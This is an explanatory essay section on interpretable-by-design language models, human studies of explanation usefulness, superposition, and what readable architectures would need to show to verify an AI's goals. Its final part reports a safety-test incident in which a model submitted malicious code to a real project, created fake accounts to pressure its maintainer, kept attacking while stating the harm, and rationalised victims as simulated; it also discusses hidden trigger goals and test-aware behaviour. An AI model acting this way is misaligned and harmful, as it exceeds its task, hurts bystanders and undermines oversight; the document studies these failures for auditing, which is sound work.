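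Mid-training therefore included short periods of steering practice on about 400 million tokens with token-level labels. One added loss trained the model to activate the concept whose vector it received, and another trained it to write words typical of that concept. In a separate comparison, this practice raised the quality score from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24, so most of the gain in concept scores probably came from the rest of mid-training. Benchmark accuracy changed little. Even after mid-training, steering only about matched the combined score that a simple prompt achieved on the earlier model.

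Successful steering is also weak evidence that predictions depend on the concept layer. The added vector changes *h* itself, and when the software recalculates *ε*, the whole altered hidden state reaches the output layer. The vector would have the same effect without the concept module.

Suppressing a concept requires another adjustment. Suppose a concept about publishing adds 0.5 to the logit of "publisher" and subtracts 0.3 from that of "problem". Subtracting four times the concept's effect lowers "publisher" by 2 but raises "problem" by 1.2, so irrelevant words can come to dominate the text. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by lowering only the logits that the concept raises. This filter is sensible, but it no longer matches the additive explanation, in which removing a concept also raises the logits it had lowered.

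### Whether a direction is a concept

Using one vector per concept assumes that a longer vector means more of the same concept and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. In November 2026, Hewitt, who had led the Backpack project, published counterexamples to both assumptions from ordinary language models.

He used gradient-based training to find vectors that steer a model towards chosen tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment. One of his vectors had four different effects at four different lengths, which contradicts the idea that a vector's length measures intensity. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

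Later layers can produce such effects because they are nonlinear. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(*x* − 2) outputs 0 when a vector sets *x* to 1, but outputs 1 when the same vector is tripled in length and sets *x* to 3. The neuron can then trigger behaviour that did not appear at all with the shorter vector.

One objection is that Hewitt searched for strange vectors, and the vectors a model normally uses may behave better. Hewitt replies that nobody has a good definition of a natural vector, and that vectors found by training steer better than those from the usual alternatives. He accepts that some directions may be linear. His experiments show that researchers cannot assume a direction is linear without testing it, but they do not show how often that assumption fails for vectors a model has learned to use.

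Steerling's final step is linear by design, so Hewitt's results do not affect how it turns concept vectors into logits. They matter more for steering, because an added vector passes through several nonlinear layers before it reaches the concept module. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* demonstrates steering towards several concepts at once. The software does this by adding the concepts' vectors, the operation that failed in Hewitt's second experiment. Steerling was trained with added vectors, which may make it more predictable than an ordinary model. Its published test results come from Guide Labs, but the weights and the code for running it are public, so outside researchers could repeat Hewitt's search on Steerling's concept vectors.

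## Whether people can use the explanations

A faithful explanation helps only if readers can use it, for example to predict the model's output, notice when the output is wrong, or correct it. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others.

Anyone who can multiply can use the lender's formula for income and debt to predict an applicant's score. Suppose most of the applicant's income was a one-off bonus. The formula has no term for bonuses, so a loan officer has to look closely at the application to notice that the score is too high. To correct the score, she also has to know how much lower it should be.

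A feeling of understanding is poor evidence of any of these abilities. People can feel they understand an explanation because it is tidy and sounds plausible, even when the prediction it explains is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) ran 19 studies of image explanations with 950 online workers and asked them to rate their own understanding. The average rating was 3.8 after the task, where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good, and it fell to 3.5 once participants saw their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better.

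### Predicting the output

People predict a model's output best when they can see its formula and it has few inputs. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first two, the model had either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either the formula or only the predictions. Both models gave the same rounded price for every ordinary apartment in the test, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

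Participants guessed each prediction before they saw it. Those with the two-input formula guessed most accurately, and those with the eight-input formula did worse than even people who saw no formula. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern among 1,000 participants who worked with models that researchers usually consider readable. The more operations a model needed, the less accurately people could run it by hand or work out how a small change to the input would affect the output. In Steerling, 160 concepts can contribute to a single logit, far more than the eight inputs in the longer formula.

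People can predict a network's output without accepting its explanation. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) showed online workers an image with the network's ten most active prototypes, each labelled with its class number and a confidence score, and asked them which class the network had chosen. Other participants judged whether each prototype marked a relevant part of its own image and whether it resembled the patch it had matched in a new image.

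| Network | Prototype marks a relevant part | Prototype resembles the matched patch | Participants predict the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |

Participants correctly predicted 96 per cent of ProtoPNet's outputs, although people accepted only 40 per cent of the similarities it claimed between prototypes and images. The prediction task was easier than it sounds because Davoodi and colleagues kept only images for which the ten prototypes alone led to the network's usual answer, and participants could often succeed by choosing the class number that appeared most often near the top of the list. Participants did badly at predicting ProtoPool's outputs because each of its prototypes belongs to several classes.

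The likeness figures may be somewhat too low, because participants saw two matches at a time and may have chosen only the better one when both were acceptable. But Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they asked people to rate the similarity of each match. The ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's own scores.

Shorter explanations do not necessarily solve this. Davoodi and colleagues trained TesNet to sort animals into seven classes using one prototype per class. The network was about 88 per cent accurate, but its prototypes looked very little like the patches they matched.

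### Noticing mistakes

The apartment experiments included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with one bathroom. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this in three of their four experiments, including one with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

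Seeing the simple formula did not help with ordinary apartments either. Participants followed its predictions no more closely than those of the hidden eight-input model, though copying the predictions would have made participants more accurate.

The fourth experiment helps to show whether people missed the odd layout or noticed it and failed to adjust, which the final estimates alone cannot reveal. Some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and for them the formula no longer made a significant difference. This suggests that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the effect to information overload.

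Kim and colleagues used bird photographs to test whether people could spot a model's errors. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was right. In another, they saw four possible answers, each with an explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. The researchers hid the species names so participants had to rely on the explanations. They compared two prototype networks with GradCAM, a post-hoc method that highlights image regions, and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions.

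| Explanation | Belief in right predictions | Belief in wrong predictions | Success at choosing among four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

If half of ProtoPNet's predictions were wrong, people who believed them at these rates would judge about 60 per cent of all its predictions correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly. When the model was wrong, people chose the right one of the four answers only 26.4 per cent of the time with GradCAM and 32.0 per cent with BagNet, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. That test did not include the prototype networks. GradCAM had the highest success rate in the table, so the networks designed to be interpretable gave people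 no clear advantage in this task.

Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

Each study had only 50 participants, and they were not bird experts. Davoodi and colleagues also object that *HIVE* used fine-grained ratings, which people interpret differently, hid the similarity scores, and grouped the prototypes by class. They add that ProtoPNet's rectangular highlights can mislead. These criticisms are reasonable, but in their own experiments they asked participants which answer the network had given, not whether it was right, so they did not test the result on error-spotting.

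Professional training helps less than one might hope. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts income from census records. Six had an additive model with its curves, and five had boosted trees with SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides each prediction among the inputs. The researchers had planted four faults in the data.

| Planted fault | Data scientists who noticed |
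|---|---|
| Age replaced by 38 for a tenth of high earners, which creates a spike in the age plot | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns that both record education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

The participants also answered two broader questions: whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work, and how they would improve it, given 20 of its mistakes. They identified 2.5 of the six issues on average, yet rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant who used the additive model saw the spike at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

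Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Here, users of the additive model answered questions about the plots more accurately than SHAP users, with more confidence and less mental effort. Confidence was some guide to accuracy on these questions, with a correlation of 0.49 between the two. But the questions tested skills such as finding the third most important input on a chart, which is easier than noticing that something is wrong with the model. When asked what the score axis on a curve plot meant, only 1.9 per cent of participants described it accurately.

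Some survey participants received plots with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, and additive-model users ended up more sceptical than SHAP users. Yet participants with the rearranged labels rated the model about as ready for use as those with the correct plots did. More experienced participants were more accurate and less willing to put the model into use. Rich Caruana, who led the pneumonia study, is a co-author, so the researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of additive models.

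### Correcting a mistake

The apartment experiments suggest that it matters whether people estimate a price before seeing the model's prediction. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that a model existed, then revised their estimates with its help. Seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the inflated price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who use such models should make their own estimate first, and that software should warn them about unusual cases.

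The researchers themselves could see from the formula that it overvalued bathrooms, and they designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit that flaw. Caruana's team likewise found the asthma pattern by studying the model's curves, and could then repair the model for all future patients. A readable model seems more useful to someone who searches it for faults in advance than to someone who has to judge one case after another.

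People can also repair prototype networks in this way, for example with the ProtoPDebug tool. Elhadri and colleagues describe another method, which uses people's preferences to learn which prototypes to reweight, replace or retrain. Both methods need each prototype to stand for one clear concept, because people cannot reliably judge a prototype that mixes several.

Koh and colleagues tested concept bottlenecks with simulated corrections that were always right, but a real user can introduce errors and make the model worse. Their independently trained bird model got 3.4 per cent of its concepts wrong. If a user who was right 95 per cent of the time overwrote every score, the error rate would rise to 5 per cent. Such a user's corrections help only if she can tell which scores are likely to be wrong.

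### Agreeing on what a concept is called

A concept layer is of little use to readers who do not recognise the names of its concepts. Madsen and colleagues tested some of the names in Steerling's concept library by listing the words that are unusually common in passages with each concept. They scored each word by dividing its frequency in those passages by its frequency in all passages, so a word that makes up 2 per cent of the text in passages with the concept and 0.1 per cent of the text in all passages scores 20.

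Nine people first looked at such lists for 100 concepts, without seeing the official names, and suggested names. They considered the concept recognisable in 55 per cent of their responses, borderline in 27 per cent, and incoherent or noisy in 17 per cent. Eight people then rated from 1 to 5 how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts. They did not know where each name came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

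The official names, which a language model wrote, averaged 3.98, and the names people suggested averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them, so the raters were not just approving anything plausible. However, the language model had worked from samples of the original tags, while the people had only the word lists.

Madsen and colleagues call the study a pilot and say it does not certify every concept in the library. It covered 34 of the 33,732 concepts, about 0.1 per cent. The word lists came from passages that a separate labelling model had tagged, not from Steerling's own activations. The study therefore supports the names as descriptions of text but does not test whether Steerling's concepts become active where their names apply. The participants also did not use the names to predict Steerling's output or find its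 mistakes.

### Measuring models instead of methods

*From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) argues that research on explaining computer vision has concentrated on building and comparing explanation methods, and has paid much less attention to how interpretable the models are and whether newer ones are any better. The literature on prototype networks fits this description. Of the 53 papers that Elhadri and colleagues surveyed, 45 propose methods and only three are analyses.

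Colin and colleagues propose two lines of work. The first compares what different models represent and compute, which researchers can already do with existing tools. The second, which is harder, tests whether the people who rely on a model can understand it. Colin and colleagues argue that this "can only be measured, not inferred", and that the people who matter are the independent evaluators on whom trust and certification depend, not experts who confirm what they already expect.

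The apartment experiments kept the predictions the same and changed how the model was presented. Comparing models would require giving similar evaluators the same task with different models. The census study came close to this, because its additive model and boosted trees were almost equally accurate (0.907 and 0.904) and the data contained known faults. Evaluators who had not planted the faults could search each model for them, and researchers could count the faults found and the false alarms.

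Such a comparison would need a separate score for each task. In the tests by Davoodi and colleagues, people found TesNet's prototypes sensible most often, but they predicted ProtoPNet's answers more accurately than TesNet's.

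## Why readability at small scale has rarely reached frontier models

No frontier developer appears to have released or announced a general-purpose model that is readable by design, although Anthropic has tried softmax linear units in a research model with 50 billion parameters and OpenAI has trained small sparse transformers. One likely cause is the number of parts. Volunteers struggled to use a price formula with eight inputs, and the most capable models have billions of weights. The other likely causes are the pressure on networks to pack features together, the lack of names for raw inputs, and cost.

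### The number of parts

If a model has a billion parts and a person needs one minute to understand each, understanding them all would take 16.7 million hours, or about 8,300 working years of 2,000 hours.

The time needed to read a model depends on what counts as a part. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured neurons in 23 open models. By its figures, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 has about 1.3 million neurons in its feed-forward layers. One person could read those neurons in 11 working years, but reading the individual weights would take 225,000 working years.

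Explaining a particular answer also requires knowing which neurons produced it. The little-known group counted how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9 per cent. In all four families of ordinary models, larger models needed more active neurons, though these were a smaller share of the total.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
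|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

At one minute per neuron, following the largest Gemma model through a single token would take more than two working years.

Automated readers remove most of this delay. Ten thousand AI agents that each read one part per minute, day and night, would finish a billion parts in about ten weeks. People would then have to trust the descriptions. Checking a random sample of 1,000 gives a good estimate of the overall error rate, but it doesn't show which of the unchecked descriptions are wrong. If the error rate is one in a thousand, there are about a million wrong descriptions to find.

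Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire had agents write descriptions of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and it was right 95 per cent of the time in a comparison with random text. That accuracy may be less useful for rare events. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the predictions are 95 per cent accurate both when it fires and when it doesn't. The second model would correctly predict 95 of the 100 firings but also raise 495 false alarms.

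A description can also be accurate about when a neuron fires but miss what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The existing automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

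### The pressure to pack features together

Superposition lets a layer hold more features than it has dimensions, so a design that forbids it should need a wider network to do the same work. The argument is strongest if networks can also compute new features in superposition, not just store existing ones.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes the AND of every pair of inputs. In a simple version, each neuron connects to a random tenth of the inputs, adds them up, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only when at least two of its inputs are present. To compute A AND B, the next layer averages all the neurons connected to both. If only A and B are present, these neurons all output 1. If only A and C are present, just the tenth that also connect to C are active, and the average is about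 0.1. The next layer can therefore distinguish the two cases, even though each neuron takes part in many ANDs and has no simple meaning of its own.

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a limit to this packing in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. For a broad class of such tasks, a network with *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 neurons could compute about 7.5 million features, compared with 10,000 at one feature per neuron. Representing features takes far fewer neurons than computing them, since the number a layer can represent may grow exponentially with its width.

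Their proof also shows that computing *m* features takes on the order of *m* log *m* bits of parameters, however the network is wired. A readable network with one neuron per AND needs about the same amount, because each neuron has only two connections, and recording which inputs they come from takes about log *m* bits. For this task, superposition reduces the number of neurons but hardly reduces the information the parameters must hold. Banning it is inefficient mainly because the readable network is very wide and most of its weights are zero, and current chips run such networks badly.

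These results concern what weights could do, but training may not find such weights. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. It did better than a network that computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to be computing in superposition. As Shi and colleagues recount, the advantage vanished when other researchers removed a term that mixed the inputs. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) tested different losses on the unmixed task. With squared error, the network still computed half of the functions and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it spread each function over five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions.

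The pressure to compute in superposition depends on the loss, and its strength in frontier models is unknown. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) adds that several mechanisms could explain a layer much narrower than its number of features, so counting dimensions cannot settle the question. There is better evidence that models store features in superposition. Liu and colleagues' study of superposition and scaling found that, in the open models it examined, the part of the loss that depends on width fell roughly in inverse proportion to width, as their theory of strong superposition predicts. They recommend encouraging superposition so that small models can match larger ones, whereas most readable designs discourage it.

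If a design prevents superposition in one part of a network, the features may move to another, such as the normalisation in models with softmax linear units or the unrestricted attention layers of the ParityTransformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that compression in ordinary transformers occurs in the hidden state shared by all layers, which has limited space, and not in the feed-forward neurons. If so, a design that prevents superposition only in the neurons does not address this compression.

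### Inputs without names

Each curve in an additive model describes one column of a table and can be labelled with that column's name. Pixels and tokens mean little without their neighbours, so most readable designs for images and text first use an ordinary backbone network to compute features that people can name. The explanation starts from those features and leaves out how the backbone computed them.

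Networks without a backbone have the same problem. Logic-gate networks work directly on pixels, and a wide Kolmogorov–Arnold layer can have 16.8 million exact curves, but the deeper gates and curves have no named meanings. Gao and colleagues warn in their survey of readable language models that sparsity doesn't guarantee clear meaning either.

The shortage of concept names is now easier to fix. Language models named Steerling's concepts and labelled its training text on a scale no team of people could have matched. It is still difficult to check that the backbone detects what each name describes.

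A fixed list of concepts also takes up a smaller share of a model's parameters as the model grows. Steerling's concept module holds about 4 per cent of the model's parameters. If Guide Labs kept the same list and doubled both the width of the hidden state and the number of layers, the module would roughly double in size while the backbone grew about eightfold, so the module's share would fall to about 1 per cent. This shrinking share fits Guide Labs' finding that the accuracy penalty is small and does not grow with scale, and is the best reason to think that a concept layer could work in a frontier model.

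By the same arithmetic, the unread share of the model rises from 96 to 99 per cent. The concept layer could still account for the last step of every prediction, but a larger backbone does more of the computation before that step, and it may represent distinctions that a concept list made for a smaller model lacks.

### Cost and incentives

Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times the computation of dense ones, mainly because graphics processors are fastest at dense arithmetic. The larger version of the ParityTransformer had a computational penalty of about eightfold. Gao and colleagues list further obstacles at scale, including memory use and unstable training.

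Steerling-8B took about 7.6 × 10²² operations to train. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at least 1,300 times as many. At that size, an eightfold compute penalty would add 7 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train Steerling more than 9,000 times. Nobody has tested a concept layer in a model that large, so the gap is not evidence that one would fail. Guide Labs' scaling curves offer limited reassurance, because they predicted Steerling's loss over a smaller jump in compute. The jump from Steerling to the frontier is at least five times as large.

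Developers do adopt unusual architectures when these save money. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This reduces the computation per token, and the design is now common in large models. It also divides the network into modules that a person could in principle study one at a time. But as Gao and colleagues note, developers usually train the router to spread work evenly rather than to give each expert a recognisable subject. Some research versions aim for readability by using hundreds of thousands of tiny experts, which makes uneven routing a bigger problem.

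The history of mixture-of-experts models suggests that developers are more reluctant to pay for a benefit their customers don't see than to adopt a new architecture. That could change. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes an industry eager for better oversight after swarms of AI agents broke containment in the summer of 2026.

### Whether ordinary neurons are readable already

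If ordinary networks are readable, developers can avoid these drawbacks. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they mostly are. He helped establish the opposite view while at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

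Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to do unrelated things became that way gradually. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that the network had packed unrelated features together. He also retrained InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer had seemed almost entirely unreadable, adding later architectural improvements but keeping its size and data the same. Nearly all of the neurons in its last layer were then easy to interpret. Those improvements were meant to help deep layers learn, so in this case readability was a side effect.

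Cammarata's percentages depend on how he counts weak activations and what he treats as a single job, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings is understood. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes Cammarata's claim.

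The companion study by Tigges and colleagues has firmer evidence. In each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the router selects experts with 4,096 neurons in total for each token. Keeping only the 320 most active and setting the rest to zero raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with values predicted from the written descriptions. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

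Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They looked at what neurons add to the hidden state and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

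These studies suggest that, without a special design, training often produces units that people can name, which weakens the second and third causes more than the first. Goodfire's figure of 320 neurons covers one layer and excludes an additional expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 8 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. It had not yet run that check on Goodfire's model.

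### Connections between readable parts

Even with a complete list of readable neurons or features, researchers would still have to explain the connections between them. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson studied these connections in a one-layer transformer they trained at Anthropic. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a hidden state of 256 numbers.

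The direct path from input tokens to output logits illustrates the difficulty. It has 16.8 million connections, one for each pairing of 4,096 possible input tokens with 4,096 possible output tokens. They all pass through the 256-number hidden state, so about 2.1 million trained numbers determine all of them. Training therefore cannot set each connection separately, and improving a useful one may create a useless one elsewhere. Turner and colleagues call these useless connections interference weights.

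In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. A person who read the largest weights first would mistake this connection for something the model had learned, although it only makes predictions worse.

Turner and colleagues wrote out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, using a separate network to find the features. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. They then ranked the connections by their effect on the model's predictions. Deleting the bottom 70 per cent raised the loss by about 0.01, and deleting 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1.

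That still leaves tens of millions. In a random sample, 48 per cent of the connections reduced the loss on average, though many by a tiny amount. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4 per cent provide 90 per cent of the total benefit. That is about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Reading them at one minute each would take 67 working years. Preserving 99 per cent of the benefit would require 45 million connections, which would take 375 working years to read.

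These totals may depend partly on the units used to describe the model. Turner and colleagues suspect the model would look much simpler in other units, for instance if one connection could link all tokens that end words to all tokens that begin them. They have not found such units, and they say their measurements do not scale well to frontier models.

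## What a readable architecture would have to show to verify an AI system's goals

Checking a system's goals requires finding the connections that determine what it pursues and showing that nothing else in the system can take over that role. It may not require reading every connection.

### Goals and topics

A goal here is something a system steers towards across many situations, taking another route if one is blocked. A topic is anything the system represents, whether or not the system pursues it. For example, a doctor and a poisoner have different goals, but both need to know which dose is lethal.

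Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, scores each possible plan as 4 × *task* + *w* × *harm* and picks the plan with the highest score. Here *task* is 1 if the plan completes the task, and *harm* is 1 if it hurts someone. The table compares agents with three different values of *w*.

| Plan | Task | Harm | Score, *w* = −5 | Score, *w* = 0 | Score, *w* = +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
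| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack someone | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 9 |
| Honest solution | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The concept "harm" has a value of 1 for the attack in all three agents, so a list of active concepts doesn't show which agent avoids harm and which seeks it. Behaviour can distinguish the agents, but only in the right situations. If no honest solution exists, the indifferent agent and the harm-seeking agent both attack. If one exists, the harm-seeking agent still attacks, while the indifferent agent has no reason to prefer either plan.

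### Stated harm and continued attacks

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the causes in simulated copies of the incident.

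During long tasks, software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it direct questions. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when allowed to continue the task, it went on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

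A direct prohibition therefore had a large effect, while evidence of harm had no measurable effect. This looks like an agent with *w* close to zero, but other explanations also fit. The model might compute "harm" only when asked about it, not during the task, or an earlier step might lower the value before the model chooses a plan. Among the models that attacked, between 11 and 57 per cent of each model's attacking runs included any written reasoning about real harm. Järviniemi and colleagues had to rely on what the models wrote, which they acknowledge they could not verify. An architecture that exposed the value of "harm" and its weight when the model acts could distinguish between these explanations.

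A second experiment placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason written when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
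| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, apparently for different reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models deterred mainly by obstacles could attack more often where attacking is easier. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

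### From a ranking to an action

To verify a goal, an auditor first needs to find the variables that rank outcomes. A chess program that scores every position it considers has such a variable by design. Readable language models mostly explain individual token predictions. Steerling can attribute the logit for "gene" to named concepts, but an attack on a software project takes thousands of tokens, and no single logit represents a comparison between the whole attack and giving up. A network may also not contain a ranking. Its apparent goal could come from many separate habits, and an auditor would then have to work out their combined effect.

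The variables must also cause the system's actions. An auditor can test this by changing a variable and checking whether the system acts as predicted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, an ordinary model, using a natural language autoencoder, which translates hidden states into text and back. They asked the model for an odd number in a prompt that also revealed a reward for even numbers, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They then edited the text the autoencoder produced so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the original and edited text back into hidden states, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. The model gave odd numbers much more often, so the information about the reward was influencing its choice. A similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

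Without such tests, it is easy to mistake a fact related to a decision's topic for a cause of the decision. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named facts, using hidden rules that depended on one to four of those facts. In one scenario, the decision was whether to violate a safety policy, given facts such as the level of oversight and whether logging was on. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, then had to predict the model's other decisions.

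When the models gave no explanation or a false one, tools that measure how sensitive the output is to each fact improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and a method that reads tokens directly from hidden states gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that these tools mostly revealed which facts were in the input and their values, and revealed much less about which facts decided the answer. The rules were simple and the investigators knew what kind of behaviour to look for, so real goals are likely to be harder to find.

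### Whether "harm" means harm

An agent can give harm the right weight and still attack if its estimate of the harm is too low. Suppose the agent with *w* = −5 classifies its victim as a simulated character and therefore estimates the harm at 0.1. The attack scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, which beats giving up. An auditor who inspected only the weight used in the final ranking would find a strong aversion to harm and conclude that the agent was safe.

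Something similar may have happened in AISI's test. Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas". It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, although human programmers who use the assistant also keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training to complete tasks encourages it, but their evidence for that is indirect.

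The label therefore has to accurately describe the whole computation that produces the variable, including the backbone, which most readable designs leave unexplained. Leakage would be especially dangerous here. If the "harm" variable also rose whenever the text resembled a safety test, the agent would avoid harm in tests but might not elsewhere, and its weights would look the same in both cases.

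### Ruling out a second goal

An auditor can show that a system has a goal by finding one set of variables and changing the system's actions through them. To show that the system has no second goal, the auditor has to account for everything else in the network. Even if the auditor completely and correctly explains how the system avoids harm, it could have another mechanism that takes over when a certain phrase appears.

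Average coverage is almost useless for detecting such a mechanism. If one token in a million bypassed the concepts entirely, Steerling's average of 87.6 per cent would fall only to about 87.5999 per cent. At that rate, a service that generates ten billion tokens a day would produce 10,000 tokens that bypass the concepts, and a single token can change "approve" to "reject".

An architecture could instead limit how much the unread residual channel can change the output on any input. Suppose the named concepts give "reject" a logit of 8 and "approve" a logit of 5, and the design prevents the residual channel from changing any logit by more than 1. In the worst case the logits become 7 and 6, so "reject" still ranks higher. The residual channel cannot reverse the order if the gap is more than twice the limit. Otherwise, the software could flag the token for review. Such a limit would probably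 reduce accuracy somewhat, and it would protect only the last step, so a second goal could still affect the output through the backbone by changing the concept values.

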